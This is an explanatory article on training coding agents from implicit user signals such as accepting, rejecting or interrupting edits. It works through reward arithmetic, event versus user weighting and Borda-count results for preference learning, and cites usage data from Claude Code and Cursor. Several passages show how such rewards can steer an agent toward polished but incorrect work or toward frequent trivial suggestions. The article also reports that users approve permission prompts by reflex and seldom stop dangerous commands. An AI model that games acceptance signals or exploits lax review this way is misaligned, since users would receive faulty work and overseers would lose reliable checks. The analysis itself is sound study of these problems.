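# Unrepresentative user feedback in agents trained on implicit signals

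## How agents are trained on what users do

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with some independence. A coding agent, for instance, reads a programmer's files, edits them, runs commands and reports back. Companies that sell coding agents improve them partly by training on customers' behaviour, such as whether people accept an edit, stop the agent halfway, keep the code or complain about it. Each of these acts is an implicit signal, meaning something a user does while working that the company treats as a judgement of the agent. A user who presses a key to accept a line of code is trying to get the code rather than rate the agent.

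Implicit signals are attractive because they cost little to collect and come from real work, whereas paid raters cost money and few users click a thumbs-up. But some users produce many more of these signals than others, and users also differ in what they know and how closely they check the agent's work. If the people who send most of the signals judge differently from the people the agent should serve, the agent learns the wrong group's judgments. How much this matters depends partly on how a keystroke is turned into something a model can learn from.

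### From a keystroke to a number

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Each action the model takes receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that it gets higher rewards. To train an agent this way on what users do, someone has to write a rule that turns users' behavior into rewards.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes about the simplest rule possible. The RLinf team, which builds open-source software for reinforcement learning, modified a free coding plugin called Continue. If the user presses the Tab key to take a suggestion, the plugin logs an acceptance. If ten seconds pass without a Tab, or the user types something else, it logs a rejection. A programmer who looks away to answer the phone has thereby rejected the suggestion. (The team lacked enough real users to train on, so its own experiments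 used an AI judge's scores instead.)

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the ambiguity of silence as a formula, with copying a chatbot's answer as the example. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 otherwise, let $T$ be 1 if the user acts on that opinion, and let $Y$ be what the company records. Then

$$Y = Y^* \cdot T.$$

The formula assumes that users act only on answers they like. A recorded copy therefore means that the user liked the answer, while a recorded zero could mean either that the user disliked it or that they were satisfied and moved on. This assumption is a bit too optimistic for coding agents. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* that programmers sometimes accept suggestions they consider flawed and then repair them by hand, so a recorded acceptance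 is ambiguous too.

### What each signal can show

A user who accepts a change has let it through but may not have read it. According to *Review and revert agent changes*, from Microsoft's editor VS Code, supported agent edits are already on disk while they await review, and pressing "Keep" only clears their pending status. Staging the files, a routine step before saving a version of the project, automatically counts as Keep. In one older type of session, a setting keeps all edits when a countdown ends. A company that treated every Keep as approval would count those edits as approved even if the user never looked at them.

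Another weakness of the acceptance rate, the share of an agent's suggestions or edits that users accept, is that an agent can raise it by offering easier things that few people would turn down, such as a closing bracket. GitHub acknowledges in *The road to better completions* that it first tuned its assistant Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that this could favour many short, simple suggestions.

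A rejection is better evidence about the moment a suggestion appeared than about its code. The suggestion may have been wrong, or it may only have been late. Jiang and colleagues collected complaints from developers at a large technology company, including that suggestions came too slowly or too often. Developers gave both as reasons for rejecting code.

Undoing an edit takes more effort than ignoring one, and it usually means the user saw something they did not want. But an undo can also remove good edits along with the bad one. VS Code lets users revert a single change or restore a checkpoint, which rolls back every affected file to an earlier point and deletes the later conversation. If a user fixes the mistake by hand instead, there is no undo to record.

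When a user interrupts an agent while it is working, the interruption is often a complaint, but not always. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the reasons Anthropic found for interruptions of its coding agent, Claude Code. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed their mind about the task. A rule that scored every interruption as a failure would penalize the agent in these last three groups, roughly one case in five, although nothing had gone wrong. The absence of an interruption is even harder to interpret, since the user may have been satisfied or may have been away.

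Coding agents also ask permission before they run certain commands. Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex. This is plausible, but the figure alone does not establish it, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, so the 97% does not reflect a general readiness to say yes. Users also approve a command before it runs, so their approval cannot show what they thought of the result.

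Whether an edit stays in the codebase is a slower signal but in some ways a better one. GitHub now counts "accepted and retained" characters, which excludes code that a programmer accepts but soon deletes. Retention is still an imperfect measure of correctness, because programmers may keep faulty code that they never look at again or delete sound code when the project changes direction.

The last signal is the follow-up message. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) had a language model read 125,528 working conversations between programmers and a coding assistant and label each user message by what it implied about the assistant's previous turn. Accepting the result and adding a new requirement implies approval, while making the same request in other words implies rejection. Excluding the opening messages that set the task, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% negative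 and only 3.5% positive. Satisfied users tend to move on without comment. Dissatisfaction is usually plain, and the labelling model was highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels.

The Qwen Team also had the labelling model record separately whether the user's judgment was fair, since people sometimes blame an assistant for doing exactly what they asked. This unusual precaution helps with complaints but does little for unnoticed mistakes, because a user who misses a bug moves on to the next requirement just as a satisfied user would. All the conversations came from the company's own senior engineers, so the proportions may not hold for other users.

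### A worked case: Cursor Tab

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published an unusually clear account of training a model on whether users accept its suggestions. Cursor's Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and, if confident enough, shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with the Tab key. The model runs at every keystroke or cursor movement. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that it was handling over 400 million requests a day at the time.

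Cursor wanted to reduce unwanted suggestions, which distract people. Sometimes no model could predict what the programmer will do next, so it is better to show nothing. One remedy is a separate filter. In 2022, GitHub Copilot used a small statistical model to score each suggestion and hide any that scored under 15%. The model had eleven inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Cursor preferred to change the Tab model itself so that it would not produce the bad suggestions.

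In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. Suppose the user will accept a given suggestion with probability $p$. The expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

If the chance of acceptance, $p$, is 0.4, showing the suggestion gives an average reward of 0.15, compared with zero for showing nothing. If $p$ is 0.1, the average reward for showing it is −0.15. The two options are equal when $p$ is 0.25, so a model that maximises reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

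The 25% rule follows from the ratio of the two payoffs and is not stated anywhere in the training. With a reward of $a$ for acceptance and a penalty of $b$ for rejection, the break-even point is $b/(a+b)$, so a company that wanted its assistant to make fewer suggestions could swap the two numbers and get a threshold of 75%. The payoffs also affect which suggestion the model makes, since the one users are more likely to accept always has the higher expected reward. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

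To get from these rewards to a better model, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses what to do, and here the policy is the Tab model, much as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the word for the language model in training. The choice is partly random. Given the same half-written function, the model might show one completion, or a different one, or nothing, each with some probability. Training raises the probability of actions that earned a high reward and lowers the probability of those that earned a low one. In symbols, where $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is now the action taken, $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes that action:

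$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

The left side is the direction in which the company should move the parameters to raise average reward. The company can estimate the right side from its logs. For each logged event, it finds the change in parameters that would have made that action more likely and multiplies it by the reward, then averages the results over all the events. An acceptance pushes the model towards repeating the action with a weight of 0.75, and a rejection pushes it away with a weight of 0.25.

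The equation holds only for on-policy data, meaning actions logged from the model that is now being trained. After each update, the old logs describe the previous model's behaviour, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more data. A full round of release and data collection took between an hour and a half and two hours, so each update is based on whoever was writing code in that window.

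The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). For example, if the old model had shown 1,000 suggestions and users had accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303. Unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487, a gain for people who dislike interruptions. These figures don't show whether the accepted code was any better, and Jackson and colleagues did not report its quality.

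GitHub saw a similar pattern with a different source of rewards. In November 2025 it released a version of its next-edit model that showed suggestions 24.5% less often than the previous version and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. GitHub had developed this model with rewards from an AI grader rather than from live acceptances, so a higher acceptance rate is weak evidence of which kind of feedback produced it. GitHub also found that its users disagreed about the right setting. Some thought the model was too eager, and others wanted it to make suggestions constantly. If everyone gets the same threshold, training with a reward like Cursor's sets it according to users' acceptances and rejections. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor has since applied a similar approach to Composer, its full coding agent.

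### Four ways in which users differ

It is natural to picture the users behind these signals as a line running from beginners, who accept everything, to experts, who check. That picture runs together four properties:

- volume of use, or how many signals a person produces (a heavy user produces many more than the typical user, whatever their skill);
- experience with the tool, or how long and how much they have worked with this agent;
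- expertise in the task, or how well they understand the problem in front of them;
- scrutiny, or how closely they check the agent's work before accepting it.

People often misjudge users' expertise because they infer it from job titles. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) treats expertise as specific to the task. In one of its examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust. In another, an accountant has never used Python but is an expert at the task because they can state exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong at the month-end close.

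The accountant might open the agent only once a month and have little experience with it. She is still an expert in accounting and checks the figures closely, though she cannot read the code. A founder might have had the same agent running all day for six months to build a shopping site. He knows the tool well, but he knows little about payment security and checks the work by clicking through the pages to see whether they load. Either could be called a novice in one sense, but the label would be badly misleading in another.

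Catching an error takes both attention and knowledge, and a user may have only one of them. The senior engineer may read every line of the Rust code and still miss a fault. A Rust programmer would see that fault at a glance, but late on a Friday may approve the code without reading it. The gap between permission prompts and plans in Claude Code also suggests that scrutiny isn't a fixed trait of a person.

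A measure of one property can partly measure another, even when the two are defined separately. Anthropic had its model Claude rate users' expertise from transcripts using three criteria, one of which was what the user asked Claude to verify. Users who check a lot will therefore tend to score as more expert. This is reasonable for Anthropic's purpose, but it makes the ratings poorly suited to testing whether experts check more.

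### What the reward leaves out

The reward in the Cursor example ignores these differences. An acceptance earns 0.75 whether it comes from the accountant or the founder, and whether the person studied the change for a minute or pressed Tab out of habit. What the model shows depends on the probability $p$ that the user will accept, which depends on the person as well as the code. Jiang and colleagues analysed 66,329 logged interactions and built a model to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. Its two most important inputs were the version of the editor and the share of earlier suggestions that the same developer had accepted. Some of the variation in that share may reflect the kind of work a person does rather than how readily they accept suggestions, but a company that records only whether each suggestion was accepted cannot tell the two apart.

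Company policy first determines which users' data can be used for training. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained models on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users, including the outputs they accept or modify, unless they opt out. It does not use data from Business and Enterprise customers, so programmers whose employers pay for those plans contribute nothing to the training, even if they check every change carefully.

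Suppose two programmers see the same faulty date calculation. One reads it, notices that it fails in leap years and rejects it, which gives a reward of −0.25. The other glances at it and accepts it by pressing Tab, which gives a reward of 0.75. The reward for accepting is three times as large in magnitude as the one for rejecting, and neither records who produced it or how carefully they looked.

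## Theory: how the mix of users changes what an agent learns

One programmer's feedback discouraged the agent from repeating the faulty date calculation, and the other's encouraged it. What the agent learns from such mixed feedback depends on how many signals come from each kind of user and how strongly each kind prefers one piece of work to another. Simple arithmetic gives the result for an agent that learns from acceptances, while the result for an agent that learns from comparisons between two answers comes from a calculation long known in voting theory.

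### Acceptance as a weighted average

Suppose an agent can handle some kind of request in several ways and cannot tell which user it is working for. Let $p_g(x)$ be the probability that a user in group $g$ accepts behaviour $x$, and let $w_g$ be that group's share of all the signals, so that the shares add up to 1. The overall acceptance rate of $x$ is then

$$P(x) = \sum_g w_g\, p_g(x).$$

An agent that maximises total acceptance will settle on the behaviour with the highest $P(x)$. The formula treats the shares as fixed, although people who like what the agent does may use it more, and people who dislike it may leave. It also assumes that all groups make the same kinds of request.

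Take two behaviours and two groups, with invented numbers. Behaviour A produces correct work 80% of the time, and the work looks plain. Behaviour B is correct only 60% of the time, but the work looks polished. Careful reviewers accept correct work and nothing else, so they accept A 80% of the time and B 60%. Lenient reviewers accept what looks good, which means A 70% of the time and B 90%. If lenient reviewers send a share $w$ of the signals, then

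$$P(A) = 0.8(1-w) + 0.7w = 0.8 - 0.1w,$$
$$P(B) = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

B overtakes A when $w$ passes one half.

The tipping point is one half only because the two preferences are equally strong. Careful reviewers accept A 20 points more often than B, and lenient reviewers accept B 20 points more often than A. If careful reviewers favour A by $d_C$ and lenient ones favour B by $d_L$, B wins once

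$$w > \frac{d_C}{d_C + d_L}.$$

A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its preference is stronger. If lenient reviewers accepted A 20% of the time and B 80%, they would need to supply just over a quarter of the signals to outweigh the other reviewers.

### Counting signals or counting users

Suppose that one user in four is lenient and that each lenient user sends four times as many signals as a careful user. For every three signals from three careful users, the lenient user sends four, or 57% of the total. The winner then depends on whether the company counts every signal equally (event weighting) or every user equally (user weighting).

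| | Weight of lenient reviewers | Acceptance of A | Acceptance of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event weighting | 57% | 74.3% | 77.1% | B |
| User weighting | 25% | 77.5% | 67.5% | A |

Training on raw logs is event weighting, because each logged event counts once in the average. In this example, switching from A to B would raise the measured acceptance rate by almost three percentage points while doubling the share of incorrect work from 20% to 40%. If a quarter of users are lenient, they have this effect once each of them sends more than three times as many signals as each of the other users.

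Websites face the same choice when they run A/B tests, experiments that show two versions of a page to randomly chosen users. (The letters have nothing to do with behaviours A and B.) Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, compare the two averages. Suppose a coding agent has $N$ users, and user $i$ accepts $k_i$ of the $n_i$ suggestions they see. Then

$$R_{\text{event}} = \frac{k_1 + \dots + k_N}{n_1 + \dots + n_N}, \qquad R_{\text{user}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{k_1}{n_1} + \dots + \frac{k_N}{n_N}\right).$$

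If all users share the same underlying rate, both formulas estimate it correctly and differ only in precision. In that case, event weighting is more precise when a user's signals are independent of one another, and user weighting is more precise when they are nearly identical. But careful and lenient reviewers have different rates, so the two formulas estimate different quantities, and more data will not remove the difference. Nie and colleagues found experiments at eBay in which one average showed that a change had helped and the other showed that it had hurt.

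In their numerical example, the shares are not fixed. A new version does better than the old one in both user segments, 83% against 67% in one and 50% against 33% in the other. Event weighting still ranks it lower, at 54% against 64%, because most of its events come from the segment with the lower rates. The two segments agree on which version is better, so the mix of events alone reverses the result.

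*Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) reports that a few "power users" often generate most of the events on online platforms, and that per-user counts were better indicators of long-run success than raw event counts.

Counting each user once does not fully remove the advantage of heavy users if the data is collected over a short period. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day experiment would include about 150 people, two thirds of them daily visitors. Under fairly mild conditions, doubling the length of the experiment only halves the bias.

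Cursor's cycle of an hour and a half to two hours is much shorter than a day. Suppose that in one such window a lenient user has a 40% chance of using the agent and a careful user has a 10% chance. Then 57% of the users who appear are lenient, and B wins under user weighting after all. If the company pooled ten windows before counting, the figure would fall to about 34%, and A would win. This assumes that each person's chance of appearing is independent from one window to the next, which overstates the benefit of pooling because people keep regular hours.

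User weighting can also make matters worse. Suppose three quarters of users are lenient and the careful quarter send four times as many signals each. Lenient reviewers then supply 43% of events. Event weighting picks A, by 75.7% to 72.9%, and user weighting picks B, by 82.5% to 72.5%. Whether event weighting does harm therefore depends on whether the heavy users are the careful ones, which can only be determined by studying real users. Event weighting also has a reasonable argument in its favor, because heavy users bring more tasks and a company may want the agent to do well on as many tasks as possible. Both methods only set how much each person's approval counts, and neither measures correctness.

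### When the agent should suggest nothing

The same average determines whether an agent makes a suggestion at all. In Jackson and colleagues' simplified account of Cursor Tab, the rewards lead the model to show a suggestion if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Suppose careful reviewers would accept a suggestion 10% of the time and lenient ones 60%. If lenient reviewers send a share $w$ of the signals, the overall chance of acceptance is $0.1 + 0.5w$, which is above 25% when $w$ is more than 30%.

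In the running example, lenient reviewers are 25% of users but send 57% of events. Weighting by user gives an average acceptance rate of 22.5%, so the model would not show the suggestion. Weighting by event gives 38.6%, so the model would show it to everyone, including careful reviewers, who reject it 90% of the time. Showing the suggestion earns an average reward of −0.15 with a careful reviewer and 0.35 with a lenient one. The model's decision depends on the share of lenient reviewers among people who reach this particular point in their code, which may differ from their share in the logs as a whole.

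A threshold on acceptance is a stand-in for what programmers presumably care about more, which is whether a suggestion saves them time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out when it does. On their account, a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is at least

$$p^* = \frac{\text{time to check it} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code after rejecting it} - \text{time to edit it after accepting it}}.$$

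The formula assumes that writing the code after a rejection takes longer than editing an accepted suggestion. If checking takes 5 seconds, writing 30 and editing 10, with no waiting, then $p^*$ is 25%. With the other times unchanged, $p^*$ is 50% for a careful reviewer who spends 10 seconds checking and 10% for a lenient one who spends 2 seconds. A single threshold for everyone doesn't account for the fact that careful reviewers accept fewer suggestions and need a higher chance of acceptance for a suggestion to be worth their time.

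### The user who accepts everything

It is tempting to think that the worst person to learn from is someone who accepts everything. For the choice between A and B, such a person makes no difference. The comparison depends on

$$P(B) - P(A) = \sum_g w_g\,[\,p_g(B) - p_g(A)\,],$$

and a user who always accepts adds the same amount to both rates, which cancels.

The cancellation also holds in the policy gradient method that Cursor uses. If a user gives every action the same reward $c$, their contribution to the average update is

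$$c \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0,$$

because the probabilities of all the possible actions always add up to 1. In a limited batch of data the constant adds noise and may slow the training down, but it does not favour one action over another.

This stops being true once the agent can choose to show nothing. Showing nothing earns 0 and gives the user nothing to accept, while any suggestion at all earns 0.75 from this user. Suppose always-accepting users send a share $v$ of the signals and everyone else accepts a given suggestion with probability $p$. The model shows it when $v + (1-v)p > 0.25$, or

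$$p > \frac{0.25 - v}{1 - v}.$$

If always-accepting users send 10% of the signals, the threshold for everyone else falls from 25% to 16.7%. If they send 20%, it falls to 6.25%. If they send more than 25%, the model does best by always suggesting something, however little the other users want it. Users who reject everything raise the threshold for everyone else, to 31.25% if they send 20% of the signals.

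Feedback from users who accept everything favours no particular content, but this also depends on the simplified reward. If longer accepted suggestions earn more, as they may under Cursor's real reward, these users will push the model towards longer suggestions as well as more frequent ones.

Acceptance skews the content when it depends on appearance. A group's influence on the choice between A and B is its share of the signals multiplied by the difference between its acceptance rates for A and B, so a high acceptance rate is a poor measure of influence. Reviewers who accept A 96% of the time and B 98% of the time are more permissive than the lenient reviewers in the running example, yet they would have to send 91% of the signals before B won.

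The pull towards short, easy suggestions, which GitHub acknowledged, would remain even if every reviewer were careful, because the first line of a function is more likely to be right than the whole function. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to rank truncated versions of the correct solutions to 164 Python problems. When the prompt already contained some of the solution's code, the top-ranked version stopped within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of one). The pattern did not appear when the prompt contained only a description of the problem, and the model was trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may already have been short. But reweighting users could not remove a bias of this kind, because it would also be present in careful reviewers' feedback.

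### Hidden context and the Borda count

Chatbot companies often train on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the two scores, $u(a)$ and $u(b)$:

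$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, training looks for the single set of scores that best fits all users' recorded choices.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what those scores mean when people judge by different criteria. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the reviewer is or how carefully they read.

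Whether a reviewer accepts a suggestion also depends on what they are doing at the time. Mozannar and colleagues report earlier work in which 21 programmers went back over 1,096 Copilot suggestions and labelled their own state of mind or activity at each one. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptances from 61.9% to 83.6%. The careful and lenient reviewers in the running example may therefore be partly the same people at different moments.

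Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count. This is the average probability that an answer beats another one from the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr(a \succ b),$$

where an answer's comparison with itself counts as one half. In elections, the corresponding rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that each voter ranks lower. The reason it appears here is fairly simple. Training adjusts an answer's score until the number of wins the model predicts for it matches the number it actually had. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with more wins ends up with the higher score, whoever gave it those wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every training objective of this sort is also a rule for collective decisions.

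Adding a third option can change the winner under this rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours, and the same numbers work for code reviewers. The third behaviour, C, looks plain and is correct 70% of the time. Two careful reviewers rank the behaviours A, C, B, three lenient ones rank them B, A, C, and everyone compares every pair. A gets seven wins, B six and C two, so A comes first although three of the five reviewers rank B first. Without C, B would beat A by three to two.

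With C among the options, lenient reviewers need more than two thirds of the comparisons to get B chosen, rather than more than half. Suppose instead that C looks polished but is wrong even more often than B. Careful reviewers then rank the options A, B, C, and lenient ones rank them B, C, A. Lenient reviewers now need only a little over one third of the comparisons, even though no one has changed their mind about A and B.

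This dependence on the alternatives remains even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers, A, B and C. The first type values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the second type values them at 3, 9 and 4, so B has the highest average value. Training ranks B above A if C makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison, but ranks A above B if C makes up 4%.

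Acceptances fit into the same scheme. Mozannar and colleagues note that one can read an acceptance as a preference for the suggestion over no suggestion. Every suggestion is then compared with the same alternative, so its win rate is its acceptance rate. This rate is the weighted average $P(x)$ again, with its tipping point of one half in the running example.

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also singles out the last condition. Product logs won't meet these conditions exactly, because the agent's own behaviour determines which suggestions people see, and a neural network that raises one answer's score tends to raise the scores of similar answers. So the theorem is probably best read as a guide to the direction of the error.

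Siththaranjan and colleagues show that scores learned from mixed judgments still rank answers by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random error to every answer. This condition would hold for distracted reviewers who misjudge plain and polished work equally often, but not for the lenient reviewers in the running example, whose errors favour B.

Comparisons also show only which answer people prefer, not how much it matters to them. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students lose information they badly need.

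No algorithm can recover how strongly users prefer one option to another from comparisons alone. Suppose half of all users gain 3 units of value from a change and the other half lose 1, so the change is good on average. If half instead gained 1 and half lost 3, the change would be bad on average. The votes split evenly in both cases, so the data are identical.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooled judgments on real data, using a public set of comparisons in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They gave the trained reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, and the one trained only on the harmlessness data preferred it 3.7% of the time. The model trained on both preferred it 25.1%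 of the time, which matches neither group's standard.

As a remedy, they propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the pooled data. A company could use a drop like this to detect that its signals mix different standards, even without knowing who sent each signal, but it would still have to decide which standard it wanted.

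Researchers disagree about how much users lose when training pools their preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the best average value a model could give its users with the average value it gives them after training. They note that if people voted for each option with a probability equal to its value to them, the vote totals would be a fair estimate of total value. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a vote follows an S-shaped curve instead, and some loss is unavoidable in the worst case. For RLHF, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially with how consistently people choose the option they value more.

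Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that such losses are not typical. They find that RLHF is nearly optimal on average when the answers in the training data come from the same distribution as the model's own outputs before training, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF respects majority preferences under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), their result assumes that only one person judges each comparison. Usage logs probably come close to meeting this assumption, since usually one user reviews each suggestion.

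But most signals may come from a minority of users. Gölz and colleagues assume that every user supplies the same number of comparisons, which rules out heavy users. Shirali and colleagues argue that weighting people unequally needs a strong justification and is rare in practice. A company that trains on raw usage logs automatically weights users unequally. In the running example, each lenient reviewer gets four times the weight of a careful one.

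## Usage data: who accepts, who interrupts and who sends the most signals

In the running example, one user in four is lenient and sends four times as many signals as each careful user. Both figures are invented, and the result depends on them. Companies' usage records partly support and partly contradict the idea that real lenient users are novices, who accept whatever the agent produces and rarely stop it. Whether the idea holds depends largely on whether "novice" means someone new to the tool or new to programming.

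### Approving and interrupting in Claude Code

The most detailed figures on interruptions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic measured experience by the number of sessions a person had had with Claude Code, and included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission at each step, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's message until the agent stops.)

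Experienced users give the agent more freedom and also stop it more often. Anthropic explains both as a single shift in how people supervise. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. A newcomer who disliked the agent's next step could refuse it at the prompt and seldom needed to interrupt. Someone who had switched the prompts off could only interrupt or complain afterwards. If this explanation is right, newcomers may object just as often, but some of their objections are logged as refused permissions rather than as interruptions.

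This probably explains part of the rise, but longer turns could have the same effect. A user who interrupts 5% of one-minute turns would interrupt almost 10% of two-minute turns if they were equally likely to step in during each minute. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt, but the cut-off for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. People also interrupt more often on complex tasks, and Anthropic suggests that experienced users' higher rate may be partly due to harder tasks. It would be better to compare newcomers and experienced users on tasks of the same difficulty, with the prompts off for both.

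Anthropic measures experience by number of sessions, which also reflects how heavily someone uses the agent. Nobody in the sample could have had an account for more than about five months, so a user with 750 sessions averaged at least five a day. Some of these heavy users may have been programming for less than a year. People who disliked the agent left before they reached 750 sessions, so part of the difference between the two ends of the curve may come from who stayed rather than from what users learned.

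Users do not always stop an agent more often as they gain experience. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the staff were presumably gaining experience. But the models and the product also improved over those months, and interventions per session are not the same as interruptions per turn.

The shift in supervision changes whose judgments a company collects when it trains on these signals. Suppose one user in ten is experienced and each experienced user sends ten times as many turns as a newcomer. Experienced users then send 53% of all turns. At Anthropic's two interruption rates, they make 67% of interruptions, so a model trained on interruptions would learn mainly from them. If they auto-approve 40% of sessions and newcomers 20%, they make only 45% of permission decisions, because auto-approved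 sessions have no prompts. A model trained on those decisions would learn slightly more from newcomers.

The 97% approval rate covers only prompts that people still see. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. The rate therefore undercounts the people most willing to approve commands. Anthropic also did not break down the 3% of rejected prompts by user experience, so readers cannot tell from this figure whether novices refuse less often.

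Anthropic also ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6% stopped it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support a new default that replaces most prompts with an automatic check.

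That default took effect for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, so many newcomers now start without most of the prompts. Previously, newcomers switched them off in only about one session in five. If Anthropic's explanation is right, these newcomers should interrupt in more than 5% of turns, since they have fewer prompts at which to object. Anthropic warned in February that the old default may have produced some of the pattern, and that software is unusually easy to supervise by stepping in late, because people can test it before they release it.

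### Accepting code from agents and from autocomplete

The fullest evidence on how often people accept an agent's code comes from a 2025 study of Cursor by Suproteem Sarkar, a researcher at the University of Chicago. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises the results. Sarkar had usage data on 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations and measured experience in years of work. For every 6.6 additional years (one standard deviation), developers' acceptance rate for the agent's code was about 6% higher, and the difference remained after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, less experienced people accepted more.

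The effect for agents is modest. If the 6% is a relative increase, a developer who accepts half of the agent's changes would accept 53% of them after another 6.6 years of experience. If the pattern held over a whole career, someone with twenty more years of experience than a beginner would accept about 19% more changes.

One explanation is that experienced developers give better instructions. An autocomplete tool guesses from the code already on the screen, and the user does little more than accept or reject the suggestion. An agent works from a request, so its success depends partly on how well the user describes the job. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) quotes Sarkar suggesting that agents may be moving the programmer's work from typing code to instructing agents and evaluating their output. Developers were 1.6 percentage points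 more likely to ask for a plan before any code for each additional 6.6 years of experience, and users who planned first accepted more of the agent's code.

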